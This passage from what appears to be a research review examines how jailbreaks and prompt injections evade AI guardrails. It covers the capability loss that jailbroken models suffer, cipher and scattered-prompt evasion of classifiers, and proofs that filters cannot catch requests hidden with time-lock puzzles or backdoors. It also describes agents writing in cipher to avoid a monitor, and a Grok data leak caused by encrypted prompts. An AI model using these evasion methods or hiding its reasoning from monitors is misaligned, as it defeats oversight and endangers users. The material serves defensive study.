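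The detectors in the test were already blocking too much. With either PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector in place, the Gemini agent's score for useful work fell from 74% to 39%. PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other detectors, but ProtectAI's detector stopped only a tenth of the attacks.

Attacks like these may avoid the conflict between passing the detector and influencing the model. A string of odd tokens can push a model towards compliance, but it also makes the prompt look stranger to a detector. An instruction that looks routine is more likely both to pass the detector and to persuade the agent, because the agent also judges whether the instruction belongs there.

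### Weighing the two sets of results

The low success rates and the high ones come from different kinds of test.

| Detector under attack | Tested by | Attacker's access | What the search rewarded | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield, jailbreak signal | Derya and Sunar | Full | Evasion only | 0 of 100 |
| JBShield, toxic signal | Derya and Sunar | Full | Both aims | 47 of 100 |
| Derya and Sunar's detector | Its developers | Full | Both aims | 7 of 100 |
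| RedVisor | Its developers | Full | Evasion only | 4–7% |
| Four earlier detectors | Zhang and colleagues | Full | Both aims | About 60% and 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues' detector | Its developers | Full | Both aims | About 17% and 13% |
| Four injection detectors, with Gemini | Nasr and colleagues | Scores and verdicts | The finished attack | 71–94% |

Every low figure comes from a search that ignored whether the attack worked, from a team testing its own detector, or both. Developers have little incentive to look hard for an attack that breaks their own work. They may also have built better detectors, since both new designs that faced a combined search were built to address weaknesses the same teams had found in older ones. But JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it, and outsiders then succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. The low figures for the newer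 detectors are therefore best treated as provisional until outsiders have attacked those detectors too.

The high figures are biased too. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a replacement for the detectors they broke, as were Derya and Sunar. Nasr and colleagues weren't proposing a detector, and some of them worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells Model Armor. But they set out to show that existing defences are weak, and a less capable attacker would do worse than they did.

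Attackers' search methods seem to matter more than their level of access, which doesn't explain the high success rates. The attackers who failed against RedVisor and the two new detectors had full access, while the search by Nasr and colleagues used only scores, verdicts and the system's responses, and the contestants had even less. GCG changes one token at a time in an added string, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods of this kind still unreliable for text. An LLM or a person can reword the whole passage while keeping its purpose in mind. A failed token search is therefore poor evidence that no prompt could both evade the detector and work.

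The conflict may also depend on the kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues tested detectors only on prompt injections, where the outsider's task can be as ordinary as sending an email. A jailbreak has to convey a request for forbidden content, which gives the detector something to recognise however politely the attacker words it, so the conflict could well be stronger for jailbreaks. The 88% average on Vicuna is a reason not to rely on that, although it comes from an older model and from detectors that read internal activity rather than text. It also counts any successful jailbreak, regardless of how good the answer was.

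The word-level algorithms Hackett and colleagues tested reward only evasion, so their evasion rates aren't comparable with the rates Nasr and colleagues report, which count only attacks that worked.

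## How much of the model's ability does an evading attacker keep?

Even when an attack passes the detector and gets an answer from the model, the answer can be wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) described this as a new phenomenon in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but GPT-4's full answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their experiments suggested that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. An attacker who wants help breaking into a website, for example, needs a jailbreak that leaves the model's coding ability intact.

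Researchers now call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. It is large for many attacks but shrinks as models get stronger, and at least one attack evades a deployed guardrail with almost no loss.

### Measuring the loss

Answers to harmful requests are hard to grade. Telling good weapons instructions from bad ones takes expertise, and even an expert would need to know how well the same model would have answered without its safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They took multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP dataset and maths problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (competition level). They measured how many the model normally got right, made it refuse such questions, then jailbroke it and graded its answers.

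The experiments used three methods to make the models refuse. Two of these were forbidding the topic in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from its operator, and training the model further on examples of refusals. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 99.6% of maths questions with the system prompt and 95.5% after the extra training.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training. They reworded harmless arithmetic problems to mention dangerous things, such as bombs instead of apples, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Because the rewording might have made the problems harder, the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and other unusual but harmless subjects, and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline.

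The formula is

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. After it has learned to refuse them, a jailbreak gets it to answer 50, and 30 of those answers are right. Its jailbroken accuracy is 30/50, or 60%, and the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. The 50 refusals don't count, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works. If refusals counted as wrong answers, accuracy would be 30% and the tax would be 62.5%.

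Nikolić and colleagues checked whether the refusal training itself had damaged the model, which would have made every jailbreak appear to reduce accuracy. They cancelled the instruction to refuse with another instruction in the system prompt, and the model's accuracy returned to normal in both maths and biology. The losses under other jailbreaks therefore came from the jailbreaks themselves.

### From almost nothing to 92%

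The eight attacks in the study reduced accuracy by very different amounts, up to 92% in maths. PAIR, in which an LLM keeps rewriting the prompt, cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on grade-school problems by 91% in one test. The model normally solved 94% of these problems, so a 91% drop would leave it solving about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example answers to forbidden questions, reduced accuracy very little.

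Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's tax and its success rate. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved the model's ability but got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. In a test on Claude, PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers more than 99% of the time, and the attacks tested reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

PAIR probably reduces the model's ability so much partly because it rewrites the question. If the rewriting drops a number or a condition from a maths problem, no model can recover it. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and also tested a version of PAIR instructed to change only the text around the question.

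But a jailbroken model can also get an intact question wrong. In one example, a many-shot jailbreak got a model to attempt a problem about two workers' pay. The model applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20, but it explained its working in detail, and an attacker without an answer key could easily have believed it.

The biology and maths figures aren't directly comparable. The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally gets 79%, so even a jailbreak that left it guessing would have a tax of only about 68%. A model that guesses at open-ended maths problems gets almost none right, so the tax can approach 100%.

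Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether larger models lose less of their ability, using Llama versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The tax was similarly high on all three for most attacks. This suggested that the tax would persist as models improved.

### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The Anthropic researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 hide the request in a cipher.

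The models would normally answer these questions, so the baseline was each model's accuracy without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions, such as telling the model to reason first or to check its own answer, and kept the best score. They reasoned that a determined attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

The table, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shows the share of normal accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 appears twice because Zhu and colleagues also tested it at maximum "thinking", a setting that lets it reason at length before it answers.

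| Model | GPQA Diamond (hard science) | WMDP (biology knowledge) | CloningScenarios (lab planning) | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 31% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 27% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 2% | 25% | 7.7% |

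The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. One set of questions, CloningScenarios, accounts for most of that 7.7%. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%.

On CloningScenarios, thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken accuracy only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the gap between them grew from 13.1 to 23.8 percentage points. The set probably has only 33 questions, because the baseline accuracies all correspond to whole numbers out of 33. Each question would then be worth about three percentage points.

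Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy mainly because they are better at reading ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues checked three models' answers on GPQA Diamond, accuracy closely tracked how often the model had decoded the question (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Sonnet 4 and later models typically lost less than 10% of their accuracy under jailbreaks without ciphers. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with or without ciphers.

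This may also explain why larger Llama models gained no advantage in the earlier study. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a better model can recover more of it. An attack that rewrites or translates the question may lose information that even a better model can't recover. The largest Llama model was also barely better than the middle one at the test questions, scoring 95.1% against 93.9% on grade-school maths, so it had little extra ability to help it resist a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues' trend is therefore more convincing for ciphers than for jailbreaks in general.

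### Reasoning, recall and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that only require knowledge. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each question set requires by comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point on WMDP but by 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged across the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

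For the three strongest models, the ranking of the five question sets by reasoning closely matched their ranking by loss. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear match, perhaps because it often failed to read the question. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because five sets are too few to confirm it and the sets also differ in subject and length.

They suggest, but didn't test, that a complex jailbreak uses up some of the capacity the model needs for the problem, and that small mistakes then build up over many steps. Nikolić and colleagues found no rise in the tax as maths problems got harder. Under PAIR, the model lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it lost even more on grade-school ones. All of those problems require some reasoning, though, so the two studies may not conflict.

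If longer reasoning does suffer more, jailbreaks should be especially damaging to performance when the model works as an agent on a task with many steps. Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which an agent could search the web and delegate work to other agents. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks cut that by 40% on average. The reductions ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

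The paper describes this test as preliminary, and a skilled attacker could lose more or less ability than it found. The agents were supposed to keep their work in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read it, but they often slipped back into plain text. An agent that stayed in cipher throughout might have done worse. But the jailbreaks were written for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose less.

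### Evasion plotted against lost ability

The tax helps defenders only when an attack gets past the guardrail, since other attacks fail anyway. There was already some evidence that evasive attacks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of kinds that had got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. The attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, taxes of 56% and 34%. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance.

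Cunningham and colleagues didn't find this reassuring. The two attacks differed so much in cost that others would probably cost less.

Zhu and colleagues measured evasion and lost ability for all 28 jailbreaks on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To measure evasion, they applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts, let the model answer and ran the latest deployed classifier on each exchange. They then plotted each jailbreak's evasion rate against how much accuracy the model lost on the harmless questions when using that jailbreak.

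An attacker wants to be in the corner of the plot with high evasion and low loss. Most of the jailbreaks were nowhere near it:

- Most had an evasion rate near zero. Some of these cost the model a lot of accuracy and others very little, but the classifier blocked them either way.
- Complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy.
- One jailbreak without a cipher evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models, with a loss of 10% to 14%.

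One automated attack reached the corner on all three models, with 92% to 100% evasion and a loss of less than 5%.

An attacker may not have to give up more of the model's ability to get a lower detection score. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 variants of the automated attack on Sonnet 4.5 and found essentially no correlation between a variant's detection score and how much it reduced the model's accuracy (r = −0.07). The evidence is weaker for the most evasive variants, because only six scored below 0.7.

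These results are consistent with the finding that attackers who rewarded their searches for completing the attack often found prompts that both evaded the detector and worked. For most of the 28 jailbreaks, evasion and ability seemed to conflict, but the automated attack shows that they don't have to, at least for questions like these.

### From harmless questions to harmful requests

The plot combines evasion measured on 25 harmful prompts with ability measured on harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues don't report how useful the answers to the harmful prompts were, so an exchange could count as an evasion even if the model refused or misread the request. This matters most for the complex ciphers, since a model that can't decode a request may produce nothing harmful for the classifier to flag.

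The evasion rates are also imprecise. A rate of 92% means that 23 of 25 prompts got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. Even 75% is far too high for a defender, but the exact position of a point on the plot shouldn't carry much weight.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the loss on harmless questions predicts the loss on harmful ones, and this assumption is the bigger source of uncertainty. Models don't normally refuse ordinary biology questions, so the jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. A jailbroken model asked for something dangerous might comply but leave out details or add errors. The earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues is more realistic in this respect because its jailbreaks had to overcome refusals, although these were usually artificial.

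The test format probably favours the attacker too. In half of the ten ways of asking, the model first reasoned about the question and then received the answer options in plain text, even if the question was in cipher. The options could help it work out a question it had only partly decoded. Someone seeking instructions for a harmful project has no list of options to offer. They also couldn't easily tell which of ten answers was best, though they could practise on harmless questions first.

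All the models came from Anthropic, which also built the classifier. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other model families, but the Llama results are a reason to check. Anthropic has released stronger models since the 2026 results, including Claude Fable 5, and these should lose even less of their ability if the trend continues.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It describes a trial in which 24 people with a science background but no experience in biology planned a dangerous biology project, and specialists graded the plans. One group of eight had only the internet, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert-developed jailbreak. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better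 than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

People in this trial got answers from the model but seemingly gained nothing from them. That is a much larger loss than we would expect from the multiple-choice results, perhaps because a long plan needs many correct answers that fit together. But the groups were tiny, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, and the trial tested only one jailbreak, from 2025. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do equally badly.

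The same document reports that jailbroken answers to eight dangerous chemistry questions usually contained less detail than answers from an unguarded model, and scored about 31% lower on average across the questions. This probably overstates how much ability an attacker loses, because the testers stopped working on each question as soon as an answer reached the passing score. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

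### Why safety cases shouldn't count on the tax

In 2025, Anthropic made a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. It argued mainly that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days. It also counted the tax, meaning the degraded answers, as "a further reduction in risk".

Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, recommended a year later that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on evasion causing a meaningful loss of ability. They argue that the loss shrinks as models improve and that one attack already avoids most of it while evading deployed classifiers. The recommendation is hard to dismiss as self-serving because it weakens an argument that Anthropic had used for its own safeguards.

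The average jailbreak tax is also the wrong figure for a capable attacker. Suppose 27 jailbreaks each reduce a model's accuracy by 30% and one reduces it by 2%. The average reduction is 29%, but an attacker who has the best one loses only 2%. The average would be more relevant to attackers who have to use whatever jailbreak they can find. They may well outnumber the capable ones, and a safety case has to cover both groups.

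The agent tasks and the 24-person trial both suggest that the tax can still be large on long, difficult projects, so developers have reason not to assume it is zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring it for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before counting it as protection.

Even an accurately measured jailbreak tax doesn't show how dangerous a jailbroken model is, because it compares the model only with its own performance without the jailbreak. On CloningScenarios, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost a quarter of its accuracy but still scored 73.2%, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7% without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better with the jailbroken stronger model than with the weaker one.

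A jailbreak can also leave nearly all of the model's ability intact and still be of little use to the attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past that model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all of them, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

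Anthropic therefore proposes grading jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", which measures how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools already available. A later draft of the scale also gives a lower score to a jailbreak that produces many useless outputs, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.

Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes this bypass look minor, since the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of the bypass. But comparing a jailbroken model with the attacker's alternatives is a sensible way to judge the added danger. The draft uses Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021, as an example. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

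## Can a filter outside the model ever catch everything?

Ciphers can get past a guardrail because the model can decode text that the guardrail can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that a filter (their word for an external guardrail) can never fully eliminate this weakness if it uses much less compute than the model it guards. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. They don't prove that any deployed model is one of these.

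Filters have to be fast and use little compute because they run on every prompt and users don't want to wait. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as powerful as the model, a company could use it in place of the model, and someone would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The point about replacing the model isn't fully convincing, since a classifier that only returns a verdict can't write an essay, however large it is. But guardrails are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

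### Hiding a request in a puzzle

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The puzzle-maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

To find it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help.

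If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and squaring r ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can skip most of this by computing (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculating 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the puzzle-maker still gets the solution quickly, but everyone else has to do the squarings.

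In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then hides these digits in the wording of an ordinary prompt.

Suppose a program writes polite emails and flips a coin to decide whether to start with "Hello" or "Hi". The attacker can replace the coin flip with the next binary digit of the hidden string. If the model has the program's rules for choosing words, it can recover the digits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these emails from the program's other emails, because the digits look random.

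### What the filter can't tell apart

Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program within a given limit on computing time can tell which source a text came from noticeably better than by guessing. The texts may still differ, and a program with more time might find the difference. For a filter, this means that

|detection rate − false positive rate| ≤ δ

where the detection rate is the share of hidden attacks it blocks and δ is a very small number. If δ is 0.1 percentage points, a filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts can block at most 1.1% of the attacks. To catch half of the attacks, it would have to block about half of the harmless prompts too.

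The main theorem applies to any model and any source of harmless prompts varied enough to hide a message in. It shows that some modified version of the model behaves like the original on nearly all harmless prompts but also answers requests hidden in prompts. It also shows that an attacker can easily produce such prompts and that fast filters can't distinguish them from the harmless ones.

The theorem assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. A quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Other time-lock puzzles might resist quantum attacks, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those. The theorem also assumes that harmful requests are rare among all possible messages, so that a harmless prompt almost never decodes to one by accident.

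The theorem also applies only if the filter is far faster than the model. If the model can take t steps, the filter must be limited to well under t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were 0.5 and the model could take a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to far fewer than a thousand. A filter allowed half as many steps as the model could fall outside the theorem.

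These steps have to happen one after another, so parameter counts are a poor guide to whether a real filter is fast enough. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version of the paper published in 2026, notes that Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and that models such as GPT-5 are much larger. But a larger model does much of its extra work in parallel. The theorem's gap is closer to the gap between a classifier that runs in a single pass and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers.

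The 2025 paper also proves two stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. In both cases, even a filter more powerful than the model fails if it can't break the encryption.

### Filtering the answer instead

In the main theorem, the modified model answers a hidden request just as the original model would answer the same request in plain text. If that answer contains weapons instructions, an output filter can still recognise and block it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a guardrail that checks both prompts and answers.

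Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters. It applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but it depends on defining harm through a "harmfulness oracle", which stands for an answer's eventual effect on the world. Neither the model nor the filter can check this effect in advance. The proof constructs a model that hides a puzzle in innocent-looking answers, and an oracle that solves the puzzle and counts the answer as harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the oracle has to be separate from the filter, because a measure of harm that the filter could compute would itself be a filter.

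Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. The theorem applies to plans like that, but is much less relevant to a harmful recipe in plain English.

The formal proof uses a puzzle so hard that no real user could solve it either. The researchers note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the theorem would then cover only filters that run in much less time than a person takes to solve the puzzle.

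Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them also fail if the hidden message can survive the rewriting, as some watermarks in text survive light editing. The theorem covers only the kinds of edits that the watermark withstands, so a filter that rewrites a prompt more thoroughly might still destroy the message.

### Does this apply to deployed models?

The theorem shows that an ordinary model can be replaced with a malicious one that filters can't protect. Its main limitation, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, is that it doesn't show that an honestly trained model already has this weakness. The attacker needs no secret from the model, but somebody must have built the model to look for hidden puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by stating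 that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived but give reasons to take it seriously. An outside auditor who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works on every possible model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. They also point out that thieves stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a weakness that had once seemed artificial. The point about auditors is strong, but it matters less to a company that filters prompts for a model it trained itself.

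The theorem also doesn't show that attacks on real systems take little effort, which has to be tested by experiment. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two filters, both in plain text and in five simple codes. Llama Guard 2 passed 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of the encoded ones. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 79% and 78% to 92%. These rates measure only how often prompts got past the filters. To check whether a model would also answer, the researchers tried one of the codes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and presented two examples.

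Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a simple code is something a small filter could learn to decode. The filter could also learn to flag any text that looks encoded, so these results illustrate the gap without testing the theorem. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a similar cipher to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, and Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that they "didn't really use any actual cryptography."

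### Moving judgment into the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so a company can't make an unsafe model safe just by putting filters around it. In the 2026 version of their paper, they write that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself uses. They want government auditors to have that access.

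The theorem on prompts leaves open whether an external filter with as much computing power as the model could work. Marinov and Fitzgerald say such a filter might still be vulnerable to prompts designed to fool it. The theorems also don't show that judgment inside the model would be enough. Ball and colleagues themselves say the attack by Fairoze and colleagues defeated safety mechanisms inside the models.

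A defender who can examine the model has a good reply to the main theorem. The modified model has to decrypt the hidden request before it can answer, so the request then exists inside the model in readable form. Anyone who could follow the model's computations would also find the step that searches for puzzles. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues more generally that external guardrails miss a rich source of evidence because they can't monitor the model's internal activity.

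But a malicious developer could hide the mechanism as well as the message. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes an earlier proof that, for one type of model, a defender with full access can't feasibly distinguish a backdoored model from an ordinary one. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a related result that covers a very broad class of programs but assumes that a powerful way of scrambling programs exists.

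These proofs assume that someone builds the backdoor on purpose. The same paper quotes the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It suggests that ordinary safety training could have a similar effect by accident, but this is a hypothesis. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) proves that defenders can remove backdoors without detecting them and without access to the model's internals. Its proofs cover only tasks with a simple mathematical structure, which writing text doesn't have.

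Access to the model's internals gives the defender more evidence, but Zhang and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks that attackers can still find prompts that make this evidence misleading.

Some attacks would remain even if the filter were as capable as the model and had access to everything inside it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that whether an agent should share information depends on the context, and that an attacker can always invent a context in which sharing it looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the rules also blocks some legitimate requests. The courier's email that asks for confirmation at a certain address poses the same problem, since a filter can't work out who owns the address just by using more computing power. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present this as an argument rather than a theorem, but it is closer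 to the situations agents face than a hidden time-lock puzzle is.

### Do larger filtering budgets help?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study filters that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. They observe that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. If every answer possible before training remains possible afterwards, the filter always has some risk left to deal with. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

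Their second theorem, like the results of Ball and colleagues, uses cryptography to hide what makes an answer harmful. The main addition is a third theorem about how much a filter can learn from a limited number of measurements. It covers filters that can only ask for statistics about the model's answers. For some kinds of harm, the share of harmful answers that remains is at least roughly

d / m

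where d measures how complicated the boundary between harmful and harmless answers is, and m is the number of measurements. This limit comes from missing information, so a faster computer wouldn't remove it. But doubling the number of measurements halves the bound, so the theorem doesn't establish a minimum level of harm that persists however large the budget gets. Dutt and colleagues give only sketches of their proofs.

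They also state that for any fixed budget, every filter allows some harm. A filter that always returns the same refusal allows none, so the claim can hold only if the filter has to let some of the model's answers through. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring their filters to accept harmless prompts.

Dutt and colleagues tested filters that could query a model up to 64 times per prompt. One filter sampled several answers and returned the one that looked least risky. The table shows the share of the answers it returned that were harmful.

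| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a "harm floor", a level above zero at which the rate stops falling. But every rate in the table was still falling between 16 and 64 queries. A bigger problem is that the study used fixed rules, based on keywords and signs of refusal, to label answers as harmful. A filter using the same rules could have blocked every answer labelled harmful, which would have brought the measured rate to zero. The remaining harm therefore reflects the particular filters in the test, not a limit on what filters can do. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their figures aren't definitive lower bounds.

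### Two gaps in practice

Attackers can evade a filter without a time-lock puzzle if the filter already processes less text at once than the model. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied small detectors that scan long prompts in segments of at most 512 tokens. Some LLMs can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. An attacker can spread an instruction through a long prompt so that no segment contains enough of it to look malicious.

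The researchers used only prompts that each detector had caught in their short form. In the most effective arrangements, every prompt got past the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and IBM's Granite Guardian, which detects toxic language. ProtectAI's detector missed 0% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the harmless text around the pieces. Scanning overlapping segments helped against some arrangements but barely helped against the most effective one.

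Zhou and colleagues report that three LLMs, including Gemini 3 Pro, correctly identified the malicious intent in prompts that had got past a detector, though they checked only a selection of these prompts. A model that identifies malicious intent may still refuse the request, so the evasion rates don't measure how often a prompt both gets past the detector and gets the model to comply.

In a demonstration from August 2026, Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, caused actual data to leak by hiding instructions in encrypted text that guardrails couldn't read. Paganini (2026) reports in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* that the attack worked on two live chatbots, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, which decrypted the instructions with their own tools for running code.

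The consequences depended on what else each chatbot could do. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that Grok sent out the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had written in the conversation. Gemini's code tool couldn't reach outside websites, so the attack couldn't steal data that way, but it got Gemini to produce dangerous instructions that its safety filters would normally block. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reports that Adversa told xAI about the attack on 3 June and followed up twice in August without a response. Google's disclosure programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

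Neither case is an example of the impossibility theorem. A detector that could process the whole prompt might have caught the scattered instructions, and a guardrail with access to the decrypted text could have checked it before the chatbot acted. Encrypted text also looks unusual, unlike the ordinary emails in the proof. Defenders can narrow both gaps by putting more resources into checking or by restricting what the chatbot can do.

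### Why the attacker can keep the meaning

The word-level algorithms change the text that both the detector and the model receive, so any wrong word also reaches the model. An attacker who exploits a gap in what the filter can process doesn't have to replace any words. The prompt still contains the original request, in a form that only the model can reconstruct.

In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, the attacker loses essentially nothing by hiding a request, because the model's answers are almost indistinguishable from its answers to the plain version. Zhou and colleagues likewise kept the original wording of their prompts and changed only how it was spread out.

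In practice, the model can still make mistakes when it reassembles or decodes the request. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may fail to reconstruct an instruction that is scattered too widely, and Zhu and colleagues found that complex ciphers made the Claude models they tested less accurate. But these errors come from the model's limits, not from a conflict between evading the filter and keeping the meaning.

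## What makes evasion harder, and what does it cost ordinary users?

The easiest way to make evasion harder is to lower the threshold for blocking, but the guardrail then blocks more harmless requests too. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests blocks 10,000 of them.

Lowering the threshold also catches few of the attacks that the detector scores as harmless with high confidence, as in Biswas's tests. Other defences are meant to raise the scores of disguised attacks without changing the scores of harmless texts.

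### What false positives cost

Because attacks are rare, even a good detector's flags are mostly wrong. The share of flags that are correct is

a × d / [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

where a is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches and f is the false positive rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of them. With f at 1%, only 0.9% of flags are correct, so staff who reviewed the flags would read about 110 harmless requests for every attack. With f at 0.05%, about 15% are correct, and they would read between five and six.

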